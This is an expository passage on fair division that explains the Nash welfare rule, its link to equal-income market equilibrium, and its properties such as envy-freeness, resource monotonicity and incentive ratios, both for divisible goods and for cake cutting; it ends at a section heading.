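To see what *i* gains, we need the fact that two bundles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. By concavity, an even mixture of the two is worth at least the average of their values, and by homogeneity, doubling the mixture doubles its value. So *i*'s utility grows by a factor of at least $1 + \varepsilon r$, and the product of all utilities grows by a factor of at least

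$$(1 - \varepsilon)(1 + \varepsilon r) = 1 + \varepsilon(r - 1) - \varepsilon^2 r.$$

This is greater than 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so the original allocation did not have the largest product. Whenever one person envies another's bundle, giving the envious person a small slice of it raises Nash welfare.

In the allocation with the largest sum of utilities, Ann has the tank and Bob has the day, but Bob values her share at three times his own. Moving a tenth of the tank to Bob cuts Ann's utility by 10% and raises Bob's by 30%, which multiplies the product of their utilities by 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17. Moving a third of the tank maximises the product, raising it from 22.5 to 30, and gives the Nash allocation.

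In the Leontief example, Ann's utility is 4/7, and Bob's share would give her only 3/7, because he has 3/7 of the tank. Bob is again indifferent, because either share gives him 5. The prices are again 1.5 for the tank and 0.5 for the day, and they follow from Bob's values alone.

### Eisenberg's theorem

The extension to these utilities comes from Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, written for the RAND Corporation. Eisenberg did not assume that utilities have derivatives. His main question was whether the total demand of many consumers looks like the demand of one, as the abstract of his 1961 journal article of the same title shows. He was not writing about fairness and does not discuss envy.

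Eisenberg showed that if incomes are fixed and utilities are concave and homogeneous of degree one, a group's total demand at any prices is the same as that of a single consumer who has all the group's money. This consumer values any stock of goods at the largest income-weighted product of utilities that the group could get from it. When incomes are equal, maximising this product is the same as maximising the Nash product.

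The argument for prices also works without derivatives. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, explain it using a different kind of demand. Instead of giving people a budget, let each person choose any bundle *y* they like, but subtract its cost from the logarithm of their utility:

$$\log u_i(y) - \sum_g p_g\,y_g.$$

Because the programme is concave, the multipliers on the supply limits can serve as prices. At these prices, each person's share in the Nash allocation is a best choice among the bundles they could buy if everyone had the same income.

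If person *i*'s share costs *c*, scaling it by a factor $\lambda$ changes the expression, by homogeneity, to $\log u_i(x_i) + \log \lambda - \lambda c$, which is largest at $\lambda = 1/c$. The share was already a best choice, so $\lambda = 1$ must be best, and therefore $c = 1$. Everyone spends exactly one token, as in the linear case.

It remains to check that nobody could have spent their token better. If another bundle cost one token or less and gave person *i* more utility, the logarithm of *i*'s utility would be larger at no greater cost, so *i* would have chosen that bundle. The Nash allocation is therefore an equal-income equilibrium. We used concavity to obtain the prices and homogeneity to show that everyone spends the same amount.

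Sources differ on who first showed that maximising Nash welfare gives an equal-income equilibrium. Caragiannis and colleagues credit Varian, while Garg and colleagues credit Eisenberg and Gale with the result for linear utilities and Eisenberg with extending it. The dates support Garg and colleagues, since Eisenberg's 1958 paper, published sixteen years before Varian's article, contains a proof for any fixed incomes, including equal ones.

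### Every equal-income equilibrium has the largest product

Conversely, every equal-income equilibrium maximises Nash welfare. Suppose person *i* has the bundle $x_i$ in such an equilibrium and $y_i$ in some other division of the same goods. If $y_i$ costs *c* tokens, person *i* could have bought the fraction 1/*c* of it with their one token. So $u_i(y_i)/c$ is at most $u_i(x_i)$, which means the ratio of *i*'s new utility to their old one is at most the cost of the new bundle.

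The new bundles together cost no more than the whole stock, and people spent at most *n* tokens on the stock. Therefore

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(y_i)}{u_i(x_i)} \le n.$$

The average ratio is at most 1, and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the product of the ratios is also at most 1. This means no other division has a larger product of utilities than the equilibrium.

As Caragiannis and colleagues explain, the inequality means that if we switch from the Nash allocation to any other, the percentage gains of those who do better add up to no more than the percentage losses of those who do worse. Researchers who study computer networks call the rule *proportional fairness* for this reason. In the fuel example, switching to the allocation with the largest total utility raises Ann's utility from 6 to 9 and lowers Bob's from 5 to 2.5. Her 50% gain equals his 50% loss, but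 the product of their utilities falls by a quarter.

### Unique utilities

The Nash rule can select more than one allocation, but each person's utility is the same in all of them. Suppose two allocations shared the largest product, 30, one with utilities of 6 and 5 and the other with 5 and 6. An even mixture of the two would give each person at least 5.5, so the product would be at least 30.25 and 30 would not be the largest. The same reasoning works for any number of people, because the logarithm of an average is greater than the average of the logarithms unless the numbers are equal.

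The allocation itself may not be unique. If Ann and Bob each valued the tank at 5 and the day at 5, giving one of them the tank and the other the day would produce the same utilities as splitting both goods equally.

With linear utilities, the prices are unique too, because the utilities are unique and each good's price is the highest value of $v_{ig}/u_i$ across people. Eisenberg notes that prices need not be unique with other kinds of utilities. For example, if two people both need fuel and machine time in equal fractions, each gets half of each good, and that bundle costs one token at any two prices that add up to 2.

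Every equal-income equilibrium maximises the product, so each person gets the same utility in all of them. We therefore never have to choose between equilibria that favour different people, as we might with more general preferences. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) add in *Competitive division of a mixed manna* that, with these utilities, we can work out how well off everyone will be from the set of utility combinations that the goods make possible, without knowing prices, budgets or individual purchases. They also point out that most empirical work in economics uses utilities of this kind, so the theorem applies widely.

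### Computing the allocation

Eisenberg's approach also gives a simpler proof that an equilibrium exists. General proofs rely on fixed-point theorems, which do not provide an efficient way of finding an equilibrium. Eisenberg's proof uses only the facts that a continuous function has a maximum over the possible allocations and that multipliers exist for a concave programme. Finding prices becomes a convex optimisation problem, so a method that keeps improving the objective cannot get stuck at an allocation that is only locally best.

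In 1975 Patz and Picur found the maximum awkward to work out by hand even with three bettors and three horses. It lay on the boundary of the set of possible allocations, so they divided the problem into nine cases and searched the edges in each. They then wrote a computer simulation in which the bettors placed their money gradually over 1,000 rounds. Its results matched the exact solutions in examples with up to four bettors and four horses.

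Convex optimisation now handles much larger problems. For linear utilities, Mehta also lists exact algorithms that are *strongly polynomial*: their number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the number of people and goods and does not depend on how large or precise the values are. Garg and colleagues note that maximising Nash welfare is a convex problem for any concave utilities, but that finding an equal-income equilibrium can be hard when the utilities are not homogeneous.

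## Moulin's case for the rule, and what holds besides the absence of envy

The comparison of the sum, the product and the worst-off person's utility comes from chapter 3 of Moulin's 2003 textbook *Fair Division and Collective Welfare*. Equal-income equilibrium comes at the end of the book. In the book's abstract, Moulin (2004) presents it as a method for dividing commodities when only people's rankings of bundles matter. The same allocation therefore appears both as a compromise between two ideas of welfare and as the outcome of a market. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) cites chapter 7 as a textbook account of this link.

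The link goes back to Eisenberg and Gale. Moulin and his co-authors added an argument that this rule is better than its main rival for goods and linear utilities. Most of that argument concerns properties other than envy-freeness.

### Finding the equilibrium without looking at the goods

The equilibrium utilities depend only on which combinations of utility Ann and Bob can reach, so any two stocks of goods that offer the same combinations lead to the same utilities. In the example where both mainly want fuel, if Ann gets a utility of *a*, up to 9, the most Bob can get is 10 − 5*a*/6. The product of the two is largest when Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5, which are their utilities in the equal-income equilibrium.

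Bogomolnaia and colleagues add that, when utilities are concave and homogeneous of degree one, the equilibrium utilities change continuously with people's values, so a small enough error in someone's report has only a small effect on how well off anyone ends up. With more general preferences, these utilities may jump.

### More goods hurt nobody

The rival is the rule from the earlier example with a generalist, which measures utilities as percentages and maximises the lowest one. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call it the *egalitarian rule*. For two people it is also called Adjusted Winner, and a website of that name applies it.

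*Resource monotonicity* requires that when the stock grows, nobody is worse off. People who own the stock in common should all share in its growth, or at least not lose from it. Also, under a rule without this property, someone may gain by destroying part of the stock or by keeping quiet about a good they have found.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin show with a small example that the egalitarian rule fails the test. Ann, Bob and Carol share some fuel, machine time and warehouse space. Then a stack of timber, which Ann cannot use, becomes available.

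| | Fuel | Machine time | Warehouse | Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Before the timber arrives, both rules give each person the good they value most, which is worth 60% of the whole stock to them. Once it arrives, the Nash rule leaves those goods where they are and splits the timber between Bob and Carol. Ann's utility stays at 3, and Bob's and Carol's rise to 5 each. But the whole stock is now worth 9 to Bob and to Carol, so 5 is only 56% of it. To even out the percentages, the egalitarian rule takes about 7% of the fuel from Ann and divides it between them. Ann's utility therefore falls from 3 to 2.8 because Bob and Carol gained timber.

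This never happens under the Nash rule. Two people who share a good have the same rate $v_{ig}/u_i$ for it, so as the stock gradually grows, their utilities stay in the same ratio for as long as they share it. Everyone connected through shared goods therefore gains or loses together. They cannot all lose, because the allocation is efficient and together they hold at least as much of the same goods as before. The pattern of who holds what changes only a finite number of times as the stock grows, and utilities do not jump when it does, so the argument covers the whole increase.

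In the example where Ann and Bob both mainly want fuel, suppose a second day of machine time becomes available. Bob gets both days and gives up some fuel, so Ann's share of the tank rises from two thirds to five sixths. Ann uses none of the machine time, but her utility still rises from 6 to 7.5, while Bob's rises from 5 to 6.25.

All this depends on linear utilities. Suppose instead that Ann needs fuel and machine time in fixed proportion, a full tank for a full day, and that Bob uses only fuel. If only a fifth of a day is available, Ann can use only a fifth of the tank, and Bob gets the other four fifths. With a full day, the Nash rule gives each of them half the tank, so the extra machine time hurts Bob. Any other efficient and proportional rule would hurt him too, because efficiency gives him at least four fifths of the tank in the first case and proportionality gives Ann at least half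 of it in the second. Bogomolnaia and Moulin trace the general conflict to a 1988 article by Moulin and Thomson.

A similar property holds when the number of people changes instead of the amount of goods. With linear utilities, a newcomer who claims a share of the same stock never makes any existing claimant better off. If we set the newcomer's share aside, the Nash rule would divide the remaining goods among the others exactly as it already has. By resource monotonicity, they would do at least as well if they divided the whole stock among themselves. The egalitarian rule also has this property.

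### Bids on goods that people do not get

In a large problem, most people get nothing of most goods. With *n* people and *m* goods, there is always an allocation that gives everyone their Nash utility and has at least (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) shares equal to zero. If ten people divide twenty goods, at least 171 of the 200 shares in such an allocation are zero. A *lost bid* is the value someone reports for a good they do not receive.

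*Independence of lost bids* requires that changing a lost bid affects no one, as long as the bid remains lost. When Ann values the tank at 9 and the day at 1, her bid for the day is lost. Her rate for the day is 1/6 and Bob's is 1/2, so the same allocation would still have the largest product if she reported any value below 3 for the day.

Under the egalitarian rule, people can easily cheat by misreporting their lost bids, the values they place on goods they don't receive. Suppose Ann values fuel, machine time and a warehouse at 6, 3 and 1, and Bob values them at 1, 3 and 6. Ann gets the fuel, Bob gets the warehouse, and they split the machine time equally. Now Ann claims that the warehouse is worth 3 to her. Her share becomes a smaller fraction of her reported value for all three goods, so the rule raises her part of the machine time from 1/2 to 8/11. Her true utility rises from 7.5 to about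 8.2, and Bob's falls from 7.5 to about 6.8. Nobody can expose the lie by watching how she uses the warehouse, because she gets none of it.

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) describes how a participant can generally gain from small lies under the egalitarian rule by exaggerating losing bids and understating winning ones. Lying about a winning bid can also help under the Nash rule, but whether to raise or lower it depends on everyone's values, so the liar needs to know much more.

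The egalitarian rule can also give someone less of a good when she comes to value it more. If Ann values the tank at 2 and the day at 1, and Bob values each at 2, Ann gets 6/7 of the tank. If she comes to value the tank at 3, she gets only 4/5 of it. Under the Nash rule, a higher bid for a good never leads to a smaller share of it.

### A characterisation that does not mention envy

Independence of lost bids is almost enough to single out the Nash rule. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that, with linear utilities, it is the only efficient rule that has this property, treats people and goods symmetrically, and satisfies two mild conditions. The first is that if people fall into two groups with no interest in each other's goods, the rule must divide each group's goods separately. The second is that if everyone agrees on the relative value of two goods, merging them into one must not change anyone's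 utility. Many rules, including the egalitarian one, satisfy all of these requirements except independence of lost bids.

The proof deals with one good at a time. For the tank, which Ann and Bob share, we can lower Ann's losing bid for the day to zero, so that only Bob wants the day. With more goods, we cut each good except the one being considered into pieces, one for each person who holds some of it, and lower everyone else's bids for each piece to zero. Merging each person's pieces leaves one contested good and at most one private good per person.

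The remaining conditions then force everyone who gets some of the contested good to be equally well off, measured in units of that good. Ann has two thirds of a tank, and Bob has one third plus a day that is worth another third of a tank to him. This means they have the same rate for the tank, as the largest product requires.

Symmetry is the only fairness condition in the theorem. The conditions imply envy-freeness, although none of them compares one person's share with another's.

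### Where the egalitarian rule does better

Suppose three people each want a different good, and a fourth person values all three goods equally. The Nash rule gives each specialist three quarters of their good and the fourth person a quarter of everything. The egalitarian rule splits each good in half between its specialist and the fourth person, so all four get half of what the whole stock is worth to them.

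Under the Nash rule the fourth person gets only the quarter that proportionality guarantees, and so gains nothing from being easy to please, while the specialists get three times as much. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept this objection as valid. The egalitarian rule always gives everyone strictly more than 1/*n*, unless splitting every good equally is already efficient. They reply that half of every good, the fourth person's share under the egalitarian rule, is too much for one of four equal owners, and that the Nash rule never gives anyone more than 1/*n* of every good. Both allocations are envy-free, so envy-freeness does not favour either one.

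Bogomolnaia and Moulin's case for the Nash rule also applies only to linear utilities. When everyone needs goods in fixed proportions, as can happen with computing resources, the egalitarian rule is envy-free too, and no person or group can gain by lying. They know of no advantage the Nash rule has there.

### No envy between groups

Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, single out the Nash rule differently, by strengthening the no-envy test. Their result is about divisible goods and linear utilities, although they were looking for fair lotteries over indivisible goods.

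Varian's group test compared groups of the same size. *Group fairness* allows the sizes to differ and adjusts for the difference. Let *S* and *T* be any two groups, which may overlap, and let *S* take everything that *T* has and divide it among its own members. If person *i* in *S* gets the bundle $y_i$ in this way, we multiply its value by the ratio of the group sizes. The original allocation is group fair if no choice of groups and no such division gives

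$$\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,u_i(y_i) \ge u_i(x_i) \quad \text{for everyone in } S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. When each group is a single person, this is envy-freeness. When *S* is one person and *T* is everybody, it is proportionality, and when both groups are everybody, it is efficiency.

The Nash rule passes because *T*'s goods cost at most |*T*| tokens at the shadow prices. A bundle that costs *c* tokens is worth to any person at most *c* times what they already have. To satisfy the inequality, each member of *S* needs a bundle that costs at least |*T*|/|*S*| tokens, and the person who strictly gains needs one that costs more. Together these bundles would cost more than |*T*| tokens, so *T*'s goods cannot supply them.

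The characterisation also uses *replication invariance*. If a rule selects an allocation, it must also select the allocation we get by making *k* copies of every person and good and giving each person's copies the same bundle as the original. Freeman and colleagues prove that any rule that is group fair and replication invariant selects only allocations with the largest product of utilities.

The copies matter because, with only the original two people, an allocation can be group fair without maximising the product. In the first example, one efficient and envy-free allocation gives Ann 90% of the tank, worth 7.2 to her, and Bob the rest of the goods, worth 6.4 to him. It is also group fair, but its product is 46.08, below the maximum of 48.

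With fifteen copies of everyone and everything, let *T* be the fifteen Bobs, and let *S* be the same fifteen Bobs and one Ann. Each Bob gives his tenth of a tank to Ann and keeps his day, which is worth 6. Multiplying by 16/15 gives 6.4, exactly what he had before. Ann gets one and a half tanks, worth 12, and the same factor raises this to 12.8. This is more than the 7.2 she had, so the allocation fails the test.

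The general proof works the same way. If an efficient allocation does not have the largest product, someone holds a slice of goods that would raise another person's utility by a larger proportion than giving it up would lower the holder's. With enough copies, each copy of the holder gives up so little that the adjustment for group size offsets the loss, while the recipient collects a slice from each copy.

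Older theorems of this kind, such as those by Debreu and Scarf and by Varian, assume that a mixture of two different but equally good bundles is strictly better than either, which rules out linear utilities. Freeman and colleagues also show that their own theorem fails under a fairly mild weakening of group fairness, but holds without replication invariance if groups may contain fractions of people.

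### Reported values and true ones

The Nash rule removes envy as measured by the values that people report. A person who reports honestly therefore does not envy anyone. The proof that Bob does not envy Ann relies on Bob's own reported values and holds whatever Ann reports. But a person who lies can gain from the lie and still envy someone by their true values.

Suppose Ann truly values the tank at 2 and the day at 1, while Bob wants only fuel and Carol wants only machine time. If everyone is honest, the tank costs two tokens and the day costs one. Ann and Bob get half the tank each, and Carol gets the day.

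Now Ann reports 3 for the tank and 2 for the day. The tank costs 1.8 tokens, the day costs 1.2, and the rule divides them as follows:

| | Tank | Day | True value to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4/9 | 1/6 | 1.06 |
| Bob | 5/9 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Carol | 0 | 5/6 | 0.83 |

Ann's utility has risen from 1 to 1.06, but she would rather have Bob's share. Bob and Carol envy nobody, although Carol has lost a sixth of her machine time because of the lie. With only two people, a lie that benefits the liar cannot leave them envious. The liar would have received at least half the value of the stock by being honest, and when there are two people, someone with at least half does not envy the other.

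Truthful rules, which give no one a reason to lie, have drawbacks. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) notes that splitting every good equally is truthful and envy-free but inefficient. Another truthful rule guarantees at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the largest possible Nash welfare, but it leaves some goods unallocated. According to Bogomolnaia and Moulin, Schummer showed in 1997 that even with linear utilities, no efficient rule that treats people at all fairly can be truthful.

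Researchers therefore ask how much someone can gain by lying. The *incentive ratio* of a rule is the largest factor, across all problems, by which anyone can raise their true utility by misreporting. For the Nash rule with linear utilities, it is 2.

*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a family of examples that approaches this bound. In one, ten people share ten goods. Nine of them value the first good at 0 and every other good at 1. The tenth person values all ten goods at 1. If everyone is honest, the tenth person gets the first good, and each person has a utility of 1. If the tenth person claims to value the first good at almost 0, they still get it, because nobody else wants it. Since their reported utility from that good is so low, the rule also gives them nearly a tenth of the other nine goods. Their true utility rises to almost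 1.9, and everyone else's falls to about 0.9. With more people, the factor by which the lie raises the liar's utility gets closer to 2.

We can see why it cannot go higher by valuing the liar's new bundle at the prices that honesty would have produced. The lie lowers the prices of some goods, and honest buyers then spend at least as much on those goods as before, so the liar makes no net gain from them. The prices of the other goods stay the same or rise. The liar bought these goods with one token at the new prices, so they would have cost at most one token at the honest prices. The lie is therefore worth at most one extra token, and a token at the honest prices buys no more than the utility the liar would have had by being honest.

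Huang and colleagues extend this argument to groups. If *c* people coordinate their lies, their proportional gains add up to at most *c*, so at least one of them no more than doubles their utility. One person can multiply their utility by up to *c* + 1 if the lies leave the others no better off. Under the probabilistic serial rule, in which people consume their favourite remaining good at equal speeds, every member can multiply their utility by close to *c* + 1.

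The bound of 2 holds for all concave utilities, not only linear ones, including those for which the Nash rule can leave envy. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove this in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. In their model people divide a budget among shared projects, but the bound carries over to private goods because we can treat each way of handing out whole goods as a project, and mixtures of these projects produce every possible division.

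Their proof does not use prices. If we switch from the honest allocation to any other, the ratios of people's new utilities to their old ones add up to at most *n*. One person's report can reduce the product of the other people's utilities by at most a factor of *e*, which keeps the sum of the other *n* − 1 ratios above *n* − 2. The liar's own ratio must therefore be less than 2.

Aziz and colleagues also studied the special case where people only say which projects they approve of. In that case, the incentive ratio of the egalitarian rule grows in proportion to the number of projects. Replacing the logarithm in the Nash objective with another strictly concave function never brings the ratio below 2. In their simulations of the Nash rule, someone could gain by lying in almost every case, but the gains were small.

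A factor of 2 is still a large gain, and the bound alone would not reassure anyone who expects the others to lie. A liar can gain that much only when there are many participants and the liar knows what all of them will report. Someone who lies without that knowledge may end up worse off than by being honest, and may envy the others.

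## Land and cake: one good that differs from place to place

So far, one litre of fuel has been as good as any other. Land is different, because Ann may want the part of a riverbank near the road while Bob prefers the part near the woods. Researchers call a single resource of this kind a *cake*. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus and his students Banach and Knaster began studying cake division in the 1940s.

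We can represent the cake as the interval from 0 to 1. Person *i* has a *value density* $f_i(x)$, which says how much they value land near the point *x*, and a piece *X* is worth

$$v_i(X) = \int_X f_i(x)\,dx$$

to them. A piece may consist of several separate intervals. Values still add up over parts that do not overlap, and a single point is worth nothing, so we can divide any piece in any proportion.

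### Goods laid end to end

If every density is constant along each of a finite number of stretches, we have the model with several goods again. Each stretch is a good, and only the amount of it that a person gets matters. Conversely, we can turn the tank of fuel and the day of machine time into a cake by laying them end to end.

In an example from Shah's lecture slides *Fair Allocation 1*, one person spreads their value evenly over the first two thirds of the cake and another spreads theirs evenly over all of it. The Nash rule gives the first person three quarters of the part both want, so the first person gets 75% of the value they place on the whole cake and the second gets 50%. *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (Aziz and Ye, 2013) uses the same translation to divide such cakes with a market equilibrium algorithm.

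Densities that vary continuously are harder to deal with. Suppose Ann's density is 1 along the whole riverbank, while Bob's is 2*x*, where *x* is the distance from the left end. The Nash rule still gives each place to the person with the highest density relative to their utility. It cuts the riverbank at $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, giving Ann the left part, worth 0.577 to her, and Bob the right part, worth 0.667 to him. At the cut, density divided by utility is 1.73 for both.

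We cannot list the goods in advance here, because the position of the cut depends on the utilities, which depend on the cut. Gao and Kroer (2020), in *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division*, extend the Eisenberg–Gale programme to a continuum of goods. They prove directly that shadow prices exist, because the standard theorem that supplies them does not apply to a continuum. They also show that some optimal solution assigns each place to just one person. When densities are piecewise linear, they reduce the problem to a finite one and solve it in polynomial time.

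For arbitrary densities, a procedure has to learn people's values by asking them what an interval is worth, or where they would cut to get a given value. Shah notes that there is no limit to how many such questions it may take to find an efficient division.

### Weller's theorem

In *Fair division of a measurable space* (1985), Weller proved that every cake has a division that is both efficient and envy-free. He also showed that there are prices at which people with equal budgets would each choose their own share of that division.

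He starts his proof by choosing a positive number for each person, dividing that person's density by it, and giving each place to whoever has the highest result. This maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so the division is efficient whatever the numbers are. To prevent envy as well, he needs numbers that are proportional to the utilities they produce.

On Ann and Bob's riverbank, equal numbers put the cut at 0.5, which gives Ann 0.5 and Bob 0.75. Using those utilities as the next pair of numbers moves the cut to 0.75, which gives Ann 0.75 and Bob 0.44. Only numbers in the ratio of 0.577 to 0.667 give utilities in the same ratio. Weller used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such numbers always exist, but the theorem gives no way to find them. With such numbers, nobody has a higher rate for any part of Bob's piece than Bob does, so the division is envy-free by the same argument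 as for goods.

These are also the conditions for the largest product of utilities, although Weller did not consider the product. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, made the connection and found a gap in his definitions. Weller called a division efficient if no other division was better for *everyone*, and his version of equilibrium can waste land:

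| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to Bob | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Price | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose Ann has the left and middle stretches and Bob has the right one. Each has spent one token, and neither can find a better piece of the cake for that price. But Ann has no use for the middle stretch, which Bob wants. In the model with goods, this would not be an equilibrium, because the test allows bundles larger than the supply, and Ann's token would buy five times the left stretch. On a cake, nobody can buy the same land twice, so the test is weaker. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai fix this by requiring people to buy only land that gives them the best value per token.

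### The Nash rule on a cake

Under this stricter definition, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that the equal-income equilibria are exactly the divisions that the Nash rule selects. The rule is therefore efficient and envy-free. They also show that nobody becomes worse off when the cake grows or when someone else leaves.

The proof relies on two older theorems about cakes. Dubins and Spanier's 1961 theorem ensures that some division has the largest product. Stromquist and Woodall showed in 1985 that, for any fraction we choose, every piece contains a part that two given people both value at that fraction of the piece. We can therefore give Ann a part of Bob's piece that they both value at the same small fraction of it, so the earlier argument about small transfers also rules out envy on a cake.

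The argument about growth is that when new land becomes available, no old land becomes more expensive, so everyone can still afford the piece they had. Suppose instead that some old land did become more expensive. Anyone who now holds some of it finds it the best value even at the new price. At the old price, it was better value to them than any land that has not become more expensive, so they must have spent their whole token on land that is now more expensive. If there are *k* such people, they used to spend *k* tokens on this land, and they can pay at most *k* for all of it now. Its total price therefore cannot have risen, which contradicts the assumption.

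Older methods of cutting a cake do not have this property. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, give this example for *cut and choose*, in which Ann cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally and Bob takes the one he prefers:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | New slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
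| Bob | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without the new slice, Ann cuts the cake in the middle and Bob gets a piece worth 6 to him. With it, she cuts after slice 3, and either piece is worth only 5 to Bob. The Nash rule also divides the original cake in the middle, with 2 for Ann and 6 for Bob, but it gives the new slice to Ann. She then has 4 and Bob still has 6, though Ann's land now lies at both ends of the cake.

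### No other welfare-maximising rule does as well

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai compare the Nash rule with other rules that maximise a sum of the form $\sum_i w(u_i)$, where *w* is an increasing function. The Nash rule uses the logarithm for *w*. Each person's utility can be the original number or a percentage of that person's value for the whole cake.

With the original numbers, only the logarithm makes the rule proportional. Suppose Ann values a uniform cake at 2*a* and Bob values it at 2*b*. Proportionality requires an equal split. For this to be the best division, no small transfer of cake in either direction can improve it, so $a\,w'(a) = b\,w'(b)$. Since *a* and *b* can be any positive numbers, $x\,w'(x)$ must be constant, and *w* must be a logarithm, up to a constant multiple and an added constant.

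When values are measured as percentages, a rule is proportional if $x\,w'(x)$ never increases with *x*. Such a rule may still produce envy, but people envy only those with a lower percentage than their own. Someone with less than 1/*n* would have to envy a person with even less, who would envy a person with less still, and so on, which is impossible with finitely many people.

Among the rules that use percentages and determine everyone's utility uniquely, only the Nash rule is both proportional and resource-monotonic. To prove this, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai let Ann and Bob split a disputed slice equally, then add land that only Bob and a large crowd want. The rule gives the crowd all the new land because its members have so little. Bob's utility is unchanged, but it is now a smaller percentage of the value he places on all the land. Unless *w* is a logarithm, the rule then moves the border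 in the disputed slice, and either Ann or Bob loses.

They summarise the main rules as follows:

| What the rule maximises | Proportional | Envy-free | Nobody loses when the cake grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of utilities | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of percentages | No | No | No |
| Lowest utility, then the next lowest | No | No | Yes |
| Lowest percentage, then the next lowest | Yes | No | No |

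### A shorter proof

*Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) proves without using prices that the Nash rule is envy-free on a cake. Suppose Ann envies Bob, and we give her his piece as well as her own. Her utility would more than double, Bob's would fall to zero, and the other *n* − 2 people's would stay the same. The ratios of new utilities to old ones would therefore add up to more than *n*.

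Dubins and Spanier's theorem also lets us mix the two divisions. For any small fraction $\varepsilon$, some division of the cake gives everyone $1 - \varepsilon$ of their old utility plus $\varepsilon$ of their new one. As $\varepsilon$ increases from zero, the logarithm of the product initially changes at a rate equal to the sum of the ratios minus *n*, which is positive. The original division therefore did not have the largest product.

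Shah calls this proof constructive, unlike Weller's, because it identifies the division as one with the largest product of utilities. It also shows that under the Nash rule, no rearrangement that hurts only one person can more than double anyone else's utility. The proof requires that a largest product exists and that, for any mixture of two possible lists of utilities, some division gives everyone at least as much utility as the mixture does.

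### One connected piece each

Scattered plots are little use to someone who wants to build a house, and a department that needs a conference room wants one unbroken booking. Suppose each person must receive a single interval. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show what can happen to the Nash rule with six slices:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
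| Ann | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If pieces need not be connected, Bob gets the two central slices and Ann the other four. Each has 8, and the product is 64. If pieces must be connected, only a cut in the middle gives each of them half of the total value, and the product is 6 × 6 = 36. Giving Ann the first two slices and Bob the other four yields 4 × 10 = 40, so the proportional division does not maximise the product. The largest product is 40.5, when Ann also gets a quarter of slice 3. She then values her own piece at 4.5 out of 12 and Bob's at 7.5, so she envies him.

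In the unrestricted problem, Ann's envy would mean that a small transfer could raise the product. If Bob gave her 1% of every part of his piece, he would lose 1% of his utility and she would gain 1.7% of hers. But this would leave her with scattered strips. The only land Bob can give her while keeping both pieces connected is at the border, in slice 3, which he values most. A strip there worth 1% of his utility would raise hers by only 1%, so moving the border does not raise the product.

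The shorter proof also fails, because it relies on mixing divisions, and connected pieces can't always give people the values a mixture would. One connected division gives Ann 4 and Bob 10, and another gives Ann 12 and Bob 0. An equal mixture would give Ann 8 and Bob 5, but if Ann has a connected piece worth 8, Bob can get at most 2.

### When connected pieces can be efficient and envy-free

Cutting the six slices in the middle is efficient among connected divisions and leaves no envy, even though the Nash rule does not select it. With two people, such a division always exists. With three, there may be none, as another example from Segal-Halevi and Sziklai shows:

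| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 | Slice 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Bob must get slice 6. If Carol is to his right, she values her piece at 3. Ann must then get everything to Bob's left for the division to be efficient, and Carol envies her because she values Ann's piece at 4. If Carol is to Bob's left and values her piece at 2 or less, the division is inefficient because she could move to slice 7 and gain without hurting anyone. If she values her piece at more than 2, it includes all of slice 3, and Ann, who values her own piece at 2 at most, envies her.

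This example needs slices that some people do not value at all. In *On the fair division of a heterogeneous commodity* (1992), Berliant, Thomson and Dunz showed that every envy-free division of a time interval is efficient. If everyone values every moment, then in any improvement each person's new interval would be worth at least as much to them as every old interval, so it could not be only part of an old one. Working along the line from both ends, we see that the cuts cannot have moved. People could only have exchanged their old intervals, and nobody preferred anyone else's to their own.

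For some cakes, requiring connected pieces does not lower the maximum Nash welfare. Barman and Rathi (2020), in *Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, consider cakes where people can be ordered so that the ratio of each person's density to the previous person's rises from left to right. Examples are Ann and Bob's riverbank and a street where everyone has a favourite spot and their densities fall away from it in bell curves of the same width. Every connected envy-free division of such a cake is efficient. The unrestricted Nash rule can also give everyone a single interval, because once Bob's rate exceeds Ann's, it stays higher.

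### Growth and departures

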